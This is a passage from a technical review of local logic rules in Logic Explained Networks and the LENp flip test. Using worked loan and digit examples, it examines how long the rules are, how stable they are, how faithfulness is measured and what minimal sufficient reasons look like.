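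The work of Gorji and Rubin offers an explanation for this length. A class rule that joins the observed rows by OR is false for every combination missing from the data, so in effect it assigns the impossible pictures to "not even". Gorji and Rubin show that treating impossible inputs as negative gives the longest reasons, while treating them as positive gives the shortest. A rule for the 4 needs all ten literals to exclude the impossible pictures, but "four" is enough if those pictures count as positive.

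### How long local rules are in practice

Nobody has reported the typical length of these local rules. Jain and colleagues call them verbose in their abstract, but give no average number of literals per rule for either the original method or LENp. The rule in their example, the .NET question, has only two literals, so it illustrates noise better than length. The complexity figures from Barbiero and colleagues and from Ciravegna and colleagues are for class rules.

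The published bird rules give some indication of how long local rules are. Many are a single conjunction, and a photograph that fits such a rule must have a local rule at least as long, because simplification can only have removed literals. The rule for the rhinoceros auklet has two literals, medium size and buff legs. The rule for the least flycatcher has ten, of which eight are absences, including NOT yellow breast and NOT black throat. These absences may well help distinguish the bird from 199 other species, so a rule's length alone doesn't show that it contains noise.

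### Would a sparser network solve the problem?

Ciravegna and colleagues acknowledge that rules can become hard to read when a network has many input concepts. They use sparsity to shorten the rules, because each concept that the network drops removes one literal from every local rule of a class.

The clearest evidence that the type of penalty matters is the toy experiment from the previous section, where the entropy penalty removed the unnecessary feature x3 for class y and the L1 penalty did not. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that L1 does too little to penalise features uncorrelated with the class, but x3 is correlated with y in their data. It is 1 in only two of the eight rows, and y is 0 in both, which gives a correlation of −1/3. The experiment therefore shows that the entropy penalty can remove a feature that is correlated with the class but unnecessary for predicting it, which is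 arguably harder than removing pure noise.

The same experiment also shows what sparsity can't do. Its other class, z, is the OR of x3 and x4. The entropy penalty led the network to select exactly these two features, so no better selection is possible. The extraction procedure nevertheless gives these local rules:

| x3 | x4 | Local rule for z | Shortest rule that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | NOT x3 AND x4 | x4 |
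| 1 | 0 | x3 AND NOT x4 | x3 |
| 1 | 1 | x3 AND x4 | x3, or x4 |

Every rule contains an unnecessary literal, which is misleading in two of the rules. Dropping x3 or x4 would make the network miss part of the class, because each is the only sign of z in one of the rows.

Stronger settings did not reliably shorten the rules on real data either. When Barbiero and colleagues varied the temperature τ and the penalty strength λ on V-Dem, the average complexity of the class rules was:

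| | λ = 10⁻⁶ | λ = 10⁻⁵ | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 4 | 1.70 | 2.50 | 3.10 | 2.00 |
| τ = 5 | 2.50 | 1.60 | 3.25 | 2.00 |
| τ = 6 | 3.30 | 2.70 | 1.80 | 2.12 |

The numbers do not fall steadily from left to right in any row, so a stronger penalty did not steadily shorten the rules. Chance variation may hide a small effect. The setting τ = 5 and λ = 10⁻⁵ gave a complexity of 1.60 here but 3.10 in the paper's main experiment, a difference almost as large as the range of the whole table. These rules were also short to begin with, so the experiment can't show how a stronger penalty would affect a class with dozens of retained concepts.

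Too much sparsity can make a local rule worse. Suppose a stronger penalty leaves the Stack Overflow model with only one of its two words for the tag "C#". If it keeps ".NET", the rule for the question about collections becomes .NET, which is correct. If it keeps "C#", the rule becomes NOT C#, which is as short as a rule can be, but its only literal is misleading.

In the loan model, sparsity would reduce fidelity. If the guarantor column is dropped from the truth table, the rule for applicant 101 becomes a AND NOT b. That rule also describes applicant 100, whom the bank refuses.

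Sparsity fails in these cases because it changes only the list of concepts for the class. The sign of each literal still comes from the input's value, and every input still receives the whole list. A later design, in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023), changes both. One small network decides whether a concept is relevant to a particular input, and another decides its sign. In the paper's example, a banana gets the rule NOT round AND yellow, with no literal for "soft", because bananas can be soft or hard. *CLMN* (2025) applies a similar pair of networks to language models.

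## Does the rule change when the input or the training run changes slightly?

A local rule from an entropy-based network rarely changes when the input changes slightly, but it can change a lot after retraining. In a ReLU network, even two nearly identical inputs can get different rules. Each kind of change needs its own test, because a rule that stays the same under one may not stay the same under the other.

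### Small changes to the input

Jain and colleagues tested small input changes with a metric called Max-Sensitivity. It compares the explanation for an input x with the explanations for slightly altered inputs y, and takes the largest difference:

Max-Sensitivity = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here f is the model, Φ is the explanation method and r is the largest change allowed. Since nobody can try every possible y, Jain and colleagues made 10 random alterations to each of 100 randomly chosen inputs, changing no feature by more than 0.02. All the methods explained the same random forest.

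| Method | Average Max-Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Original LEN | 0.00 |
| LENp | 0.00 |
| LIME, with feature values sorted into bins | 1.40 |
| LIME, with the original feature values | 1.40 |

Max-Sensitivity can't be negative, so an average of zero means that none of the 1,000 alterations changed a rule. Jain and colleagues attribute this to training a LEN once on all the data, whereas LIME fits a new linear model for every explanation. But training once is not enough by itself to keep the rules stable, because a ReLU network is also trained once and still selects concepts separately for each input.

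In an entropy-based network, the input affects the rule only through the rounding step, which depends on whether each score is above or below 0.5. The rule from the original method therefore can't change unless a score crosses that threshold.

LIME's score of 1.40 is harder to interpret because it depends on the scale of LIME's weights and has no natural maximum. LIME also makes its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different weights. Jain and colleagues report no test on unchanged inputs, which would separate this effect from sensitivity to the input. A score of zero doesn't make an explanation good either, since a method that gave every input the same rule would also score zero.

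### What happens when a score crosses 0.5

Suppose that the bank from the earlier sections, which approves a loan if a AND (b OR c), has a separate network that scores each concept from an applicant's documents. A second scan of the same documents lowers the score for long employment from 0.51 to 0.49:

| Scores for a, b and c | Rounded values | Decision | Local rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.51, 0.90) | 111 | approve | a AND b AND c |
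| (0.95, 0.49, 0.90) | 101 | approve | a AND NOT b AND c |

The change is no larger than those Jain and colleagues tested, and the decision stays the same, but the literal b, which was only redundant, has become NOT b, which is misleading. A fall from 0.90 to 0.51 would not have changed the rule.

The shorter rule a AND c is correct for both scans, so removing the unnecessary literal also removes the instability. However, a AND b is equally short and also correct for the first scan, but it fails on the second.

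Longer rules have more literals that can flip. Suppose each retained concept independently has a 1% chance of being close enough to 0.5 for a slight change to push it across. A rule with two literals then has about a 2% chance of containing at least one such concept, and a rule with ten has nearly a 10% chance.

Small changes to text inputs are unlikely to move a word's score across 0.5. Jain and colleagues scored words by TF-IDF, which compares how often a word occurs in one question with how common it is in all questions. A missing word scores zero, so a change of 0.02 leaves it far from 0.5. They acknowledge that larger changes would alter LEN explanations too. LENp explanations can also change in another way, because LENp keeps or drops a literal by comparing two model outputs. If the outputs are almost equal, a small change in the input could reverse their order, although this did not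 happen in the test.

### Deliberate changes

Random changes are a mild test, because an attacker can search for the most damaging one. In a photograph, an attacker can alter pixels so that a concept score crosses the threshold while the predicted class stays the same. *Factor Graph-Based Interpretable Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that remove relevant concepts from an explanation, add irrelevant ones, or do both. In the paper's example, the network still classifies a picture as a dog, but the explanation lists "wings" and "plume".

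Their defence, AGAIN, checks the predicted concepts against a list of weighted rules from outside the network, for example that two concepts never occur together. It flags an explanation if the concepts break too many important rules. It then changes the concept values to fit the rules better and passes the corrected values to the classifier. Li and colleagues report that its explanations were more comprehensible than those of existing concept-based models on three datasets, including the bird photographs. Because the defence relies on these rules, it can wrongly flag a genuine but unusual combination of concepts as an attack.

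LENs can supply such rules themselves. Ciravegna and colleagues extracted rules from unaltered bird photographs, then used the rules to reject pictures whose predicted species and attributes contradicted each other. Rejecting these pictures made a classifier under attack considerably more accurate, and the longer rules from ReLU networks protected it better than the shorter ones from mu networks.

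### Different inputs of the same class

The ReLU network selects concepts separately for each input, so Ciravegna and colleagues warn of "strong differences" between the rules for samples of the same class.

The first ReLU network from the earlier section on sparse networks shows how close two such samples can be. It approves an applicant if a + c + ReLU(b − c) − 1.5 is positive:

| Scores for a, b and c | b − c | Sum for this applicant | Value | Local rule |
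|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.81, 0.80) | 0.01 | a + b − 1.5 | 0.31 | a AND b |
| (1, 0.80, 0.81) | −0.01 | a + c − 1.5 | 0.31 | a AND c |

No concept crosses 0.5, and the network gives both applicants exactly the same output. The rule changes because a hidden neuron switches off when c overtakes b. ReLU networks therefore have additional thresholds, which a reader can't see from the concept scores. Jain and colleagues tested only the entropy-based design, so the zero they measured doesn't carry over to ReLU networks.

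Both rules in this example are true of both applicants, so neither is wrong. Some variation within a class is necessary. Applicants 110 and 101 qualify for different reasons, and giving them the same short rule would hide the difference. Variation is a problem when two applicants qualify for the same reason but get different rules.

Ciravegna and colleagues did not measure how much local rules differ within a class. The greater length of the ReLU network's class rules is only indirect evidence of such differences, and for the handwritten digits those rules were slightly shorter than the mu network's.

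### Retraining the network

Researchers who retrain a network usually start from new random weights or use a different part of the data. Ciravegna and colleagues measured the effect on class rules with a metric they call consistency, which counts how often the same concepts reappear. They compared either five random starting points or five cross-validation runs, each of which leaves out a different fifth of the data.

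The paper doesn't give an exact formula for consistency. A natural reading is to take every concept that appears in at least one run, find the share of runs that include it, and average these shares. Suppose five loan networks all use a, three also use b, and the other two also use c. The shares are 100%, 60% and 40%, which average to a consistency of 67%. On this reading, the lowest possible score with five runs is 20%, when no concept appears in more than one run.

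The next table gives the average complexity of the class rules, in literals, and then their consistency. MIMIC-II is the dataset of intensive-care patients. The last row comes from the separate paper on the entropy-based network.

| Method | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu network | 15.8; 71.43% | 9.1; 41.67% | 14.7; 76.92% |
| ReLU network | 39.5; 53.75% | 18.4; 64.62% | 60.6; 44.17% |
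| Psi network | 20.6; 27.62% | 5.4; 38.00% | 16.0; 41.43% |
| Decision tree | 66.6; 40.49% | 30.2; 72.00% | 45.9; 21.47% |
| Bayesian rule lists | 57.7; 30.48% | 145.7; 73.33% | 8.9; 42.86% |
| Entropy-based network | 3.5; 28.75% | 3.1; 46.25% | 3.7; 35.52% |

If the lowest possible score is 20%, the psi and entropy-based networks chose largely different concepts for the intensive-care patients in each run. The mu network was much more consistent on both the patient and bird data. Ciravegna and colleagues found no method that was most consistent on every dataset. They suspect that consistency is higher when the parts of a dataset resemble each other.

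The scores for the digits are weak evidence of stability. The mu, ReLU and entropy-based networks all reached 100%, but a rule that includes all ten digits can't gain or lose a concept. The metric also ignores negation and how concepts combine, so "a AND b" and "NOT a OR b" count as identical.

The two papers give the same figures, to two decimal places, for the three methods they both test, so they probably share those runs. Comparisons between the entropy-based network and the mu or ReLU network are still rough, because the entropy paper used only cross-validation, while Ciravegna and colleagues don't state which datasets they tested with new starting points instead. Each percentage also summarises five runs and has no margin of error, so the gap between 28.75% and 27.62% could easily be chance, though the gap between 28.75% and 71.43% probably reflects a real difference.

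Averaged over the four datasets, consistency is 62% for Bayesian rule lists, 53% for the entropy-based network and 51% for the psi network. The entropy paper calls its network a close second, but it is 9 points behind the rule lists and only 2 points ahead of the psi network.

### Are shorter rules less reproducible?

A short rule has to leave out most of the available concepts, so there is more room for runs to differ in which ones they leave out. The V-Dem results for the five methods in the paper by Ciravegna and colleagues fit this idea, because the longer a method's rules were, the more consistent they were. But on MIMIC-II, the mu network's rules were both the shortest and the most consistent of the five, and on the birds dataset there is no clear pattern.

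These comparisons are between methods that differ in much more than rule length. A better test would be to train one design at several strengths of its sparsity penalty and measure consistency at each. The entropy paper varied the penalty on V-Dem but reported only accuracy and complexity.

In another experiment, Ciravegna and colleagues found that rules of about the same length can differ greatly in consistency. They gave LENs twelve concepts for each picture of a handwritten digit (the ten digits, "even" and "odd") and had the networks sort the pictures into two groups without labels.

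| Network | Agreement with the even/odd division | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psi | 99.90% | 2.00 | 100% |
| Mu | 94.91% | 2.30 | 35% |
| ReLU | 96.87% | 2.15 | 45% |

The psi network's rules for its groups always used only "even" and "odd". The other two networks' rules sometimes included other concepts, although they were hardly longer. A short rule is therefore reproducible if training reliably leads to the same few concepts.

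### Why several rules fit equally well

Concepts tend to be correlated, so different sets of concepts often fit the training data equally well. If the applicants with a verified income are exactly those with a tax record, "income verified AND guarantor" and "tax record AND guarantor" give the same answers on all the bank's data. The random starting weights may then determine which rule the applicant sees.

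The published rules for the black-footed albatross show this kind of substitution. The mu network's rule has ten literals and the ReLU network's has four, and the only concept they share is medium size. But the first includes a solid wing pattern and a hooked seabird bill, while the second excludes a multicoloured wing pattern and an all-purpose bill. These are nearly the same observations, but consistency counts them as different concepts, so it can make rules look less stable than they are.

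Statisticians call the existence of many equally accurate models the *Rashomon effect*, and the collection of such models a *Rashomon set*. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in networks that predict concepts from a picture and then a class from the concepts. They trained ten such networks from different random seeds and kept those that performed within about 1.5 percentage points of the best one on both concepts and classes. They then used SHAP to list the ten most important concepts in each network.

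The combined list of concepts had 43 entries for a dataset of animal photographs and 51 for the birds. It would have had ten if all the networks had relied on the same concepts. When Feng and colleagues deliberately trained networks to differ, the lists grew to 59 and 63, again without a meaningful loss of accuracy. One of these networks recognised beavers almost entirely by what they lack, such as stripes, while another relied partly on their teeth and small size.

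These lists rank concepts over a whole dataset, so they don't show how much a rule for one picture would change. Networks trained with different seeds also made fairly similar predictions about which concepts were in a picture. For two similar birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, the networks' concept predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.80, where 1 means the predictions are proportional. The networks seem to differ more in how they use the concepts than in which ones they detect.

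*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls it *decision-basis multiplicity* when equally accurate models assign an input to the same class based on different features. This is the case that matters most for local rules. For example, two such models could refuse the same person a loan for different reasons.

The explanation method can itself add instability, but one experiment suggests that the model usually contributes more. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared five models trained from different seeds with five runs of the explanation method on a single model, using data from four online courses. Feature scores varied widely between the models but much less between the runs, which barely differed in two of the courses. LENs extract rules without any randomness, so if the data stay the same, any change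 in the rule must come from the network.

Logical rules for graph neural networks show similar instability. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, compared the parts of molecules that appeared in the rules over three runs with different seeds:

| Method | Mutagenicity | BBBP |
|---|---|---|
| LogicXGNN | 66.67% | 60.00% |
| GraphTrail | 37.50% | 20.00% |
| GLGExplainer | 40.00% | no rules |

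Mutagenicity and BBBP are two datasets of molecules. GLGExplainer, by Azzolin and colleagues, builds its rules with an entropy-based LEN. It first has to learn its concepts from the molecules, which adds a source of variation that a LEN with named concepts doesn't have. LogicXGNN takes its concepts from structures that recur in the data, which may be why its rules are more stable. About a third of LogicXGNN's explanation still changed between runs, though three runs are too few for a precise estimate.

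One proposed remedy is to fix the list of concepts before training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this because even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. With a fixed list, explanations from different runs at least use the same vocabulary, but they can still differ. In the bird experiments, every LEN chose from the same 108 attributes, and consistency still ranged from 36% to 77%.

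### What "noisy" means

Jain and colleagues called the local rules of LENs "noisy", but they are very unlikely to have meant that small input changes disturb the rules. The original LEN already scored zero on Max-Sensitivity, so LENp could not improve on it. Their example of noise, the misleading literal NOT C#, is also stable, because the word "C#" is missing from the question and its score stays far below 0.5 after any small change.

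"Noisy" therefore mostly refers to misleading terms. Instability under retraining is a separate fault, which Jain and colleagues did not test for. LENp can remove NOT C# from a rule, but it starts from the concepts the trained network retained, and a retrained network may retain different ones.

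## Does testing each term by flipping it remove the noise?

Flipping each term removes most of the misleading literals from a local rule, but it often leaves redundant ones. It can also remove too many when several literals can replace one another. LENp, Jain and colleagues' improved version of LEN, flips one literal at a time and keeps the rest of the input fixed. This shows whether the prediction depends on that literal, but not whether the literals left in the rule are enough to guarantee it.

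### The algorithm

LENp starts from the finished rule of the original LEN:

1. Take the original local rule for the input, and record the model's score for the predicted class.
2. Copy the input and flip one of the rule's concepts in the copy, so that a present word becomes absent or an absent word becomes present.
3. Record the model's score on the copy.
4. If the score fell, label the literal "good". Otherwise label it "bad".
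5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every literal in the rule, starting from the original input each time.
6. Join the good literals with AND.

Testing a rule with m literals takes m + 1 runs of the model. The test only determines which literals stay, and does not change their signs.

In the Stack Overflow example, the original rule for the tag "C#" is NOT C# AND .NET. Jain and colleagues don't give the model's scores, but suppose they are as follows:

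| Words in the question | Score for the tag "C#" |
|---|---|
| ".NET" only (the actual question) | 0.70 |
| "C#" and ".NET" | 0.95 |
| neither | 0.10 |
| "C#" only | 0.90 |

Adding "C#" raises the score from 0.70 to 0.95, so NOT C# is dropped from the rule. Removing ".NET" lowers the score to 0.10, so .NET stays as the only term in the new rule.

Jain and colleagues describe bad terms as those "despite which" the model made its prediction, and leave them out "for ease". These terms could still be useful to a reader, as in "C# because of .NET, although the word C# is missing".

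The paper also compares LENp with Anchors, an earlier rule-based method that uses a similar test but reports only words that are present. LENp tests absent words too, so it can keep a word's absence in the explanation when that absence supports the prediction.

The published description is inconsistent about what to do if flipping a term leaves the score unchanged. In the text, Jain and colleagues call a term bad only if the flip raises the score, so a tie makes the term good, but in their pseudocode a tie makes it bad.

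The pseudocode also doesn't define the flipped value of a concept with a graded score, since it only calls for a copy "with term flipped". If long employment has a score of 0.51, subtracting it from 1 gives 0.49, which will hardly change the model's output. Setting it to 0 could change the output a lot.

### The loan model with yes/no decisions

Jain and colleagues don't discuss redundant terms, but their pseudocode is short enough to run by hand on the loan model, which approves an applicant if a AND (b OR c). The results below come from doing so. At first, let the model's output be a plain yes or no:

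| Applicant | Literal tested | Applicant after the flip | Decision after the flip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | a | 001 | refuse | keep |
| 101 | NOT b | 111 | approve | drop |
| 101 | c | 100 | refuse | keep |
| 111 | a | 011 | refuse | keep |
| 111 | b | 101 | approve | drop |
| 111 | c | 110 | approve | drop |

Applicant 101 gets the rule a AND c, which is correct and no longer includes the misleading NOT b. Applicant 111 gets the rule a, which does not guarantee approval, because the bank refuses applicant 100, who also has a verified income.

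The second rule fails because long employment and the guarantor can replace each other. The applicant can lose either one without losing the loan, so each literal appears unnecessary when tested alone. LENp then removes both at once without checking the result.

Treating ties as good, as the paper's text does, would avoid this mistake but bring back the original problem. The explanation for applicant 111 would keep all three literals, and the one for applicant 101 would keep the misleading NOT b.

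With yes/no outputs, the pseudocode keeps a literal exactly when every set of literals that guarantees the decision contains it. If flipping a literal changes the decision, no set without that literal can guarantee the decision. If flipping it changes nothing, the other literals together already guarantee the decision. For applicant 111, both a AND b and a AND c guarantee approval, and only a appears in both, so the pseudocode keeps only a.

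The same problem affects the country rules from V-Dem, where lacking any one of five things is enough to make a country "not an electoral democracy". LENp gives the right rule, NOT fair elections, for a country that lacks only free and fair elections. But if a country lacks two or more of the five, no single flip changes the decision, so LENp drops every literal and returns an empty AND, which is true of every country, including the democracies. This happens for 26 of the 31 combinations that count as undemocratic.

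### How common is redundancy in text?

Text often contains several words that support the same prediction. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." Deleting any one of the three adjectives would leave the review positive.

Their experiments suggest that such cases are common. They used a language model to classify sentences, averaging 19 words each, as positive or negative. One of the methods they tested, occlusion, scores each word by how much the prediction changes when only that word is removed. This is similar to LENp's test, but occlusion produces scores instead of a rule and ignores absent words.

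Deleting the word with the highest occlusion score changed the predicted class in 26.4% of sentences. With two classes, if deleting this word doesn't change the prediction, deleting any other single word won't either. In the remaining 73.6% of sentences, a flip test on yes/no outputs would discard every word present in the sentence. The model was not a LEN and its inputs were not selected concepts, so this percentage could be quite different for LENp.

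### Graded scores keep redundant terms

LENp normally compares probabilities, so exact ties may be rare. Suppose the bank's model calculates the score 2a + b + c − 2.5 and approves applicants with a positive score. It makes the same eight decisions as before.

Applicant 111 now has a score of 1.5. Flipping a lowers it to −0.5, and flipping either b or c lowers it to 0.5. All three literals are good, so the rule remains a AND b AND c, which is correct but just as verbose as the original.

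The next table compares the two versions for all eight applicants. For a refusal, a literal is good if flipping it makes refusal less likely.

| Applicant | Decision | Rule with yes/no outputs | Rule with graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | approve | a (wrong) | a AND b AND c |
| 110 | approve | a AND b | a AND b |
| 101 | approve | a AND c | a AND c |
| 100 | refuse | NOT b AND NOT c | NOT b AND NOT c |
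| 011 | refuse | NOT a | NOT a |
| 010 | refuse | NOT a | NOT a AND NOT c |
| 001 | refuse | NOT a | NOT a AND NOT b |
| 000 | refuse | no literals (wrong) | NOT a AND NOT b AND NOT c |

The original rules have 24 literals in total, and the shortest correct rules would have 12. LENp leaves 10 literals when it uses yes/no outputs, and gets two of the eight rules wrong. When it uses graded scores, it leaves 17 and gets all eight rules right. Both versions remove every misleading literal.

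The two wrong rules are for the strongest and the weakest applicant. These decisions are the easiest for the bank, but they also have the most redundant evidence.

A graded score does not always prevent ties. The two small ReLU networks described earlier make the same eight decisions, and both give applicant 111 a score of 0.5. Flipping b or c leaves the score at 0.5, so LENp again returns the rule a. A random forest can also produce ties, because its score doesn't change unless the flip affects at least one of its trees.

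### When a concept's effect depends on other concepts

The rules in the last column are all correct because each concept in that model always pushes the score in the same direction. LENp drops only the concepts whose current values count against the prediction. Changing those values can only strengthen the prediction, so the remaining literals guarantee the prediction.

This guarantee no longer holds if concepts interact. For example, two drugs might each help a patient slightly but be dangerous together. A model that predicts recovery might give a score of 0.7 with neither drug, 0.8 with either one alone and 0.1 with both. For a patient who takes neither, flipping either drug's term from absent to present raises the score, so LENp discards both terms. The rule then doesn't mention the drugs, although taking both would reverse the prediction.

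Flipping can also create impossible inputs. In the ten-literal rule for a picture of a 4, flipping "four" produces a picture of no digit, and flipping "NOT zero" produces a picture of both a 0 and a 4. The network was not trained on such combinations, so its scores for them may mean little.

Suppose the network nevertheless gives a higher score for each even digit and a lower one for each odd digit. LENp would then drop the four misleading negations but keep those of the five odd digits. The rule would shrink from ten literals to six, though it needs only one.

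### The faithfulness test

Jain and colleagues tested whether the explanations identify features that the model uses. They used 100 samples and the same random forest as in their test of small input changes. Explaining all of the roughly 15,000 Stack Overflow tags would have taken too much computation, so they tested only three: "C#", "Java" and "Python". They tuned each method to give the best results it could within 15 minutes.

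Their measure is the area under the *most-relevant-first* curve, or AUC-MoRF. It works as follows:

1. Rank the features from most to least relevant according to the explanation.
2. Alter the most relevant feature and record the model's score.
3. Alter the next feature as well, leaving the earlier change in place, and record the score again.
4. Continue to the end of the list and average the height of the resulting curve.

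In symbols, with D features:

AUC-MoRF = 1/(D − 1) × Σ (f(y⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) + f(y⁽ᵏ⁾)) / 2, summed from k = 2 to D

Here f is the model being explained and y⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k alterations. A low value means the score fell early and stayed low, which suggests the explanation put influential features first.

| Method | Average AUC-MoRF | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LENp | 0.0489 | ± 0.0117 |
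| LIME, with the original feature values | 0.3919 | ± 0.0159 |
| LIME, with feature values sorted into bins | 0.4413 | ± 0.0171 |
| Original LEN | 0.4985 | ± 0.0283 |

LENp's value is about a tenth of the original LEN's and an eighth of the better LIME version's. The gap is far too large to be due to chance variation among the samples. The original LEN did worse than both versions of LIME, which supports the complaint that its local rules are noisy.

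### Does the measure favour LENp?

LENp chooses terms by flipping features, and AUC-MoRF evaluates them by altering features. Because the two procedures are similar, LENp should do well on AUC-MoRF, so the result could be partly circular.

Some measures are completely circular. Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion achieves the best possible result on two measures that remove one feature at a time, because occlusion calculates the effect of each removal. One measure checks whether deleting the top word changes the predicted class, and the other checks whether the ranking of the words matches the size of their individual effects.

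AUC-MoRF is different because its alterations accumulate, and the proof doesn't apply. Zhou and Shah also tested a closely related measure, *comprehensiveness*, which deletes the top-ranked words one after another and averages the fall in the model's score. Higher is better:

| Method | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|
| Search for the best ranking on this kind of measure | 0.740 |
| LIME | 0.682 |
| SHAP | 0.612 |
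| Occlusion | 0.509 |
| Random order | 0.218 |

Occlusion did clearly worse than LIME here, so testing features one at a time doesn't guarantee a good result when the alterations accumulate. LENp's advantage over LIME is therefore not simply a result of how the measure is defined.

The comparison with the original LEN is less independent, because LENp removes the literals whose flips raise the score, and flipping those literals early would raise the AUC-MoRF curve. Some improvement over LEN was therefore likely from the start.

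The overlap between the two tests also depends on which model LENp queries. The measure uses the random forest, but the pseudocode refers only to "model", which could mean either the forest or the LEN trained to imitate it. If LENp queries the forest, selection and evaluation use the same function. Its success on the forest is stronger evidence if it queries the LEN, because the results then had to transfer between models.

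The documentation for PyTorch Explain suggests that Jain and colleagues used the LEN, since its explanation function expects a "pytorch model" and random forests normally come from other software. However, they don't state whether they ran the experiment this way.

### The missing ranking

AUC-MoRF needs a ranked list, but the literals in an AND have no order. Jain and colleagues don't explain how they ranked them. They could have used the network's relevance scores or the size of the change after each flip. Ranking by the size of the change would make the selection and the evaluation more alike.

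It is also unclear how the paper ranks features outside the rule. The paper defines D as the number of input features, which for text would be the whole vocabulary. A rule with five literals ranks only the first five features, so most of the curve would depend on an order the rule does not provide.

D may instead count only the features in the explanation. The paper divides by D − 1 "when D > 1", a condition that would hardly be necessary if D counted a whole vocabulary, though it could be a precaution against dividing by zero. If D does count the literals, a rule with one literal always scores a perfect 0, because the sum from k = 2 to 1 has no terms.

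For the C# question, using the scores supposed earlier, altering ".NET" and then "C#" gives 0.10 and then 0.90, an average of 0.50. If D counts both words, LENp and the original LEN can each score 0.50, provided the original ranks ".NET" first. If D counts only the literals in the rule, the original still scores 0.50, but LENp scores 0 because its rule has one literal. Part of LENp's advantage would then come from the length of its rules.

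Jain and colleagues report no random ranking as a baseline, so it is hard to tell whether the original LEN's 0.4985 is better than chance. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists random selection among the usual baselines in its catalogue of explanation measures.

### A low score does not show that a rule is sufficient

According to DFKI, altering the most relevant features first tests whether an explanation has found necessary features. To test whether the explanation is complete, researchers remove the least relevant features first and check that the prediction stays the same. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) makes the same distinction. Its sufficiency measure keeps only the chosen features and checks whether the model remains confident, and its comprehensiveness measure removes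 them and checks whether confidence falls.

The faulty rule for applicant 111 shows why both tests are necessary. The rule is a, so the first change removes the verified income and the bank refuses the loan. It still refuses whatever happens to b and c. The rule therefore gets an AUC-MoRF of 0 over the three features, the best possible value, even though a verified income alone does not secure a loan.

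A measure designed for rules can miss the same error. DFKI describes one that alters an input to break a rule's conditions, then counts how often the prediction changes. The rule a would also score well on this measure, because an applicant who loses a verified income always loses the loan. The error appears only when a stays fixed and the other two concepts change.

Jain and colleagues did not report a sufficiency test or the fidelity of individual local rules. Their result is good evidence that LENp finds influential terms, but it doesn't show how often those terms are enough to produce the prediction.

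### Limits and later use

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset and compared LENp only with LIME. They suggest also comparing it with SHAP, Anchors and LORE, another method that produces local rules. They did not test models that process words in sequence, such as the transformers behind modern language models, because a LEN needs a fixed set of concepts as input.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the faithfulness test. The code is in the authors' public software library, but the flip test is optional. Its setting, "good_bad_terms", is off by default, and the LEN tutorial on PyPI doesn't turn it on, so someone who follows the tutorial gets the original local rules.

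Later applications have also used the original rules. *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (2023), which explains a network that classifies tissue images, defines the local rule as the AND of all the concept values, without testing their effects.

In *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks*, Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024) used LENs to detect malicious Windows programs. Giannini also co-wrote the LENp paper. The only part of LENp the team discusses is its method of building global rules, which they consider too slow when there are many local rules and leave out of their experiments. They use the original definition of a local rule.

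One of their rules classifies a program as malware if it has a high-entropy section, is not a DLL, and has no debug information. High entropy means the bytes look almost random, often because the program's author compressed or encrypted the code to hide it. A DLL is a file of shared code that other programs load. A cybersecurity expert found the rule plausible and said missing debug information is typical of malware.

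The expert's judgement can't show whether the network used "NOT a DLL" as evidence of malware or whether the term is in the rule only because it was true of the program. Flipping that concept would show whether it raised or lowered the program's malware score, but not whether the other two conditions are enough without it.

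## What is the shortest rule that still guarantees the prediction?

In the loan model, the shortest rule that guarantees a decision has one or two literals, depending on the applicant. With yes/no outputs, LENp's one-literal rule for applicant 111 did not guarantee approval.

A *sufficient reason* is a set of features that, held at their values on the input, guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, write the condition for a classifier f, an input x and a set of features S as

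f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every input z

The left side takes the features in S from x and the rest from z. The set of all features always meets this condition, so the interesting reasons are the short ones. "Short" can mean two things:

- A reason is *subset-minimal* if removing any feature destroys the guarantee.
- A reason is *cardinality-minimal* if no other sufficient reason for the same prediction has fewer features.

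The loan model, a AND (b OR c), shows the difference:

| Applicant | Decision | Subset-minimal reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | approve | a AND b; a AND c |
| 110 | approve | a AND b |
| 101 | approve | a AND c |
| 100 | refuse | NOT b AND NOT c |
| 011, 010, 001 | refuse | NOT a |
| 000 | refuse | NOT a; NOT b AND NOT c |

Applicant 000 has two subset-minimal reasons, but only NOT a is cardinality-minimal. The other has two literals, neither of which guarantees the prediction on its own.

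Subset-minimal reasons are also called *abductive explanations* or *prime implicants*. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) distinguishes the two terms. A prime implicant is defined for the whole classifier, as a condition that guarantees a class but would no longer do so if any literal were removed. It is an abductive explanation only for inputs that satisfy it. For example, a AND b is a prime implicant of approval, and it explains the decisions on applicants 111 and 110 but not the one on 101.

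### Deleting one literal at a time

A simple algorithm finds a subset-minimal reason:

1. Start with the full conjunction for the input.
2. Free one concept, so that it can take any value.
3. Use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, to look for an input that fits the remaining literals but gets a different prediction.
4. If there is no such input, delete the literal permanently. Otherwise put it back.
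5. Go on to the next literal, starting from the rule as it now stands.

For applicant 111, with the literals in the order a, b, c, the algorithm runs as follows:

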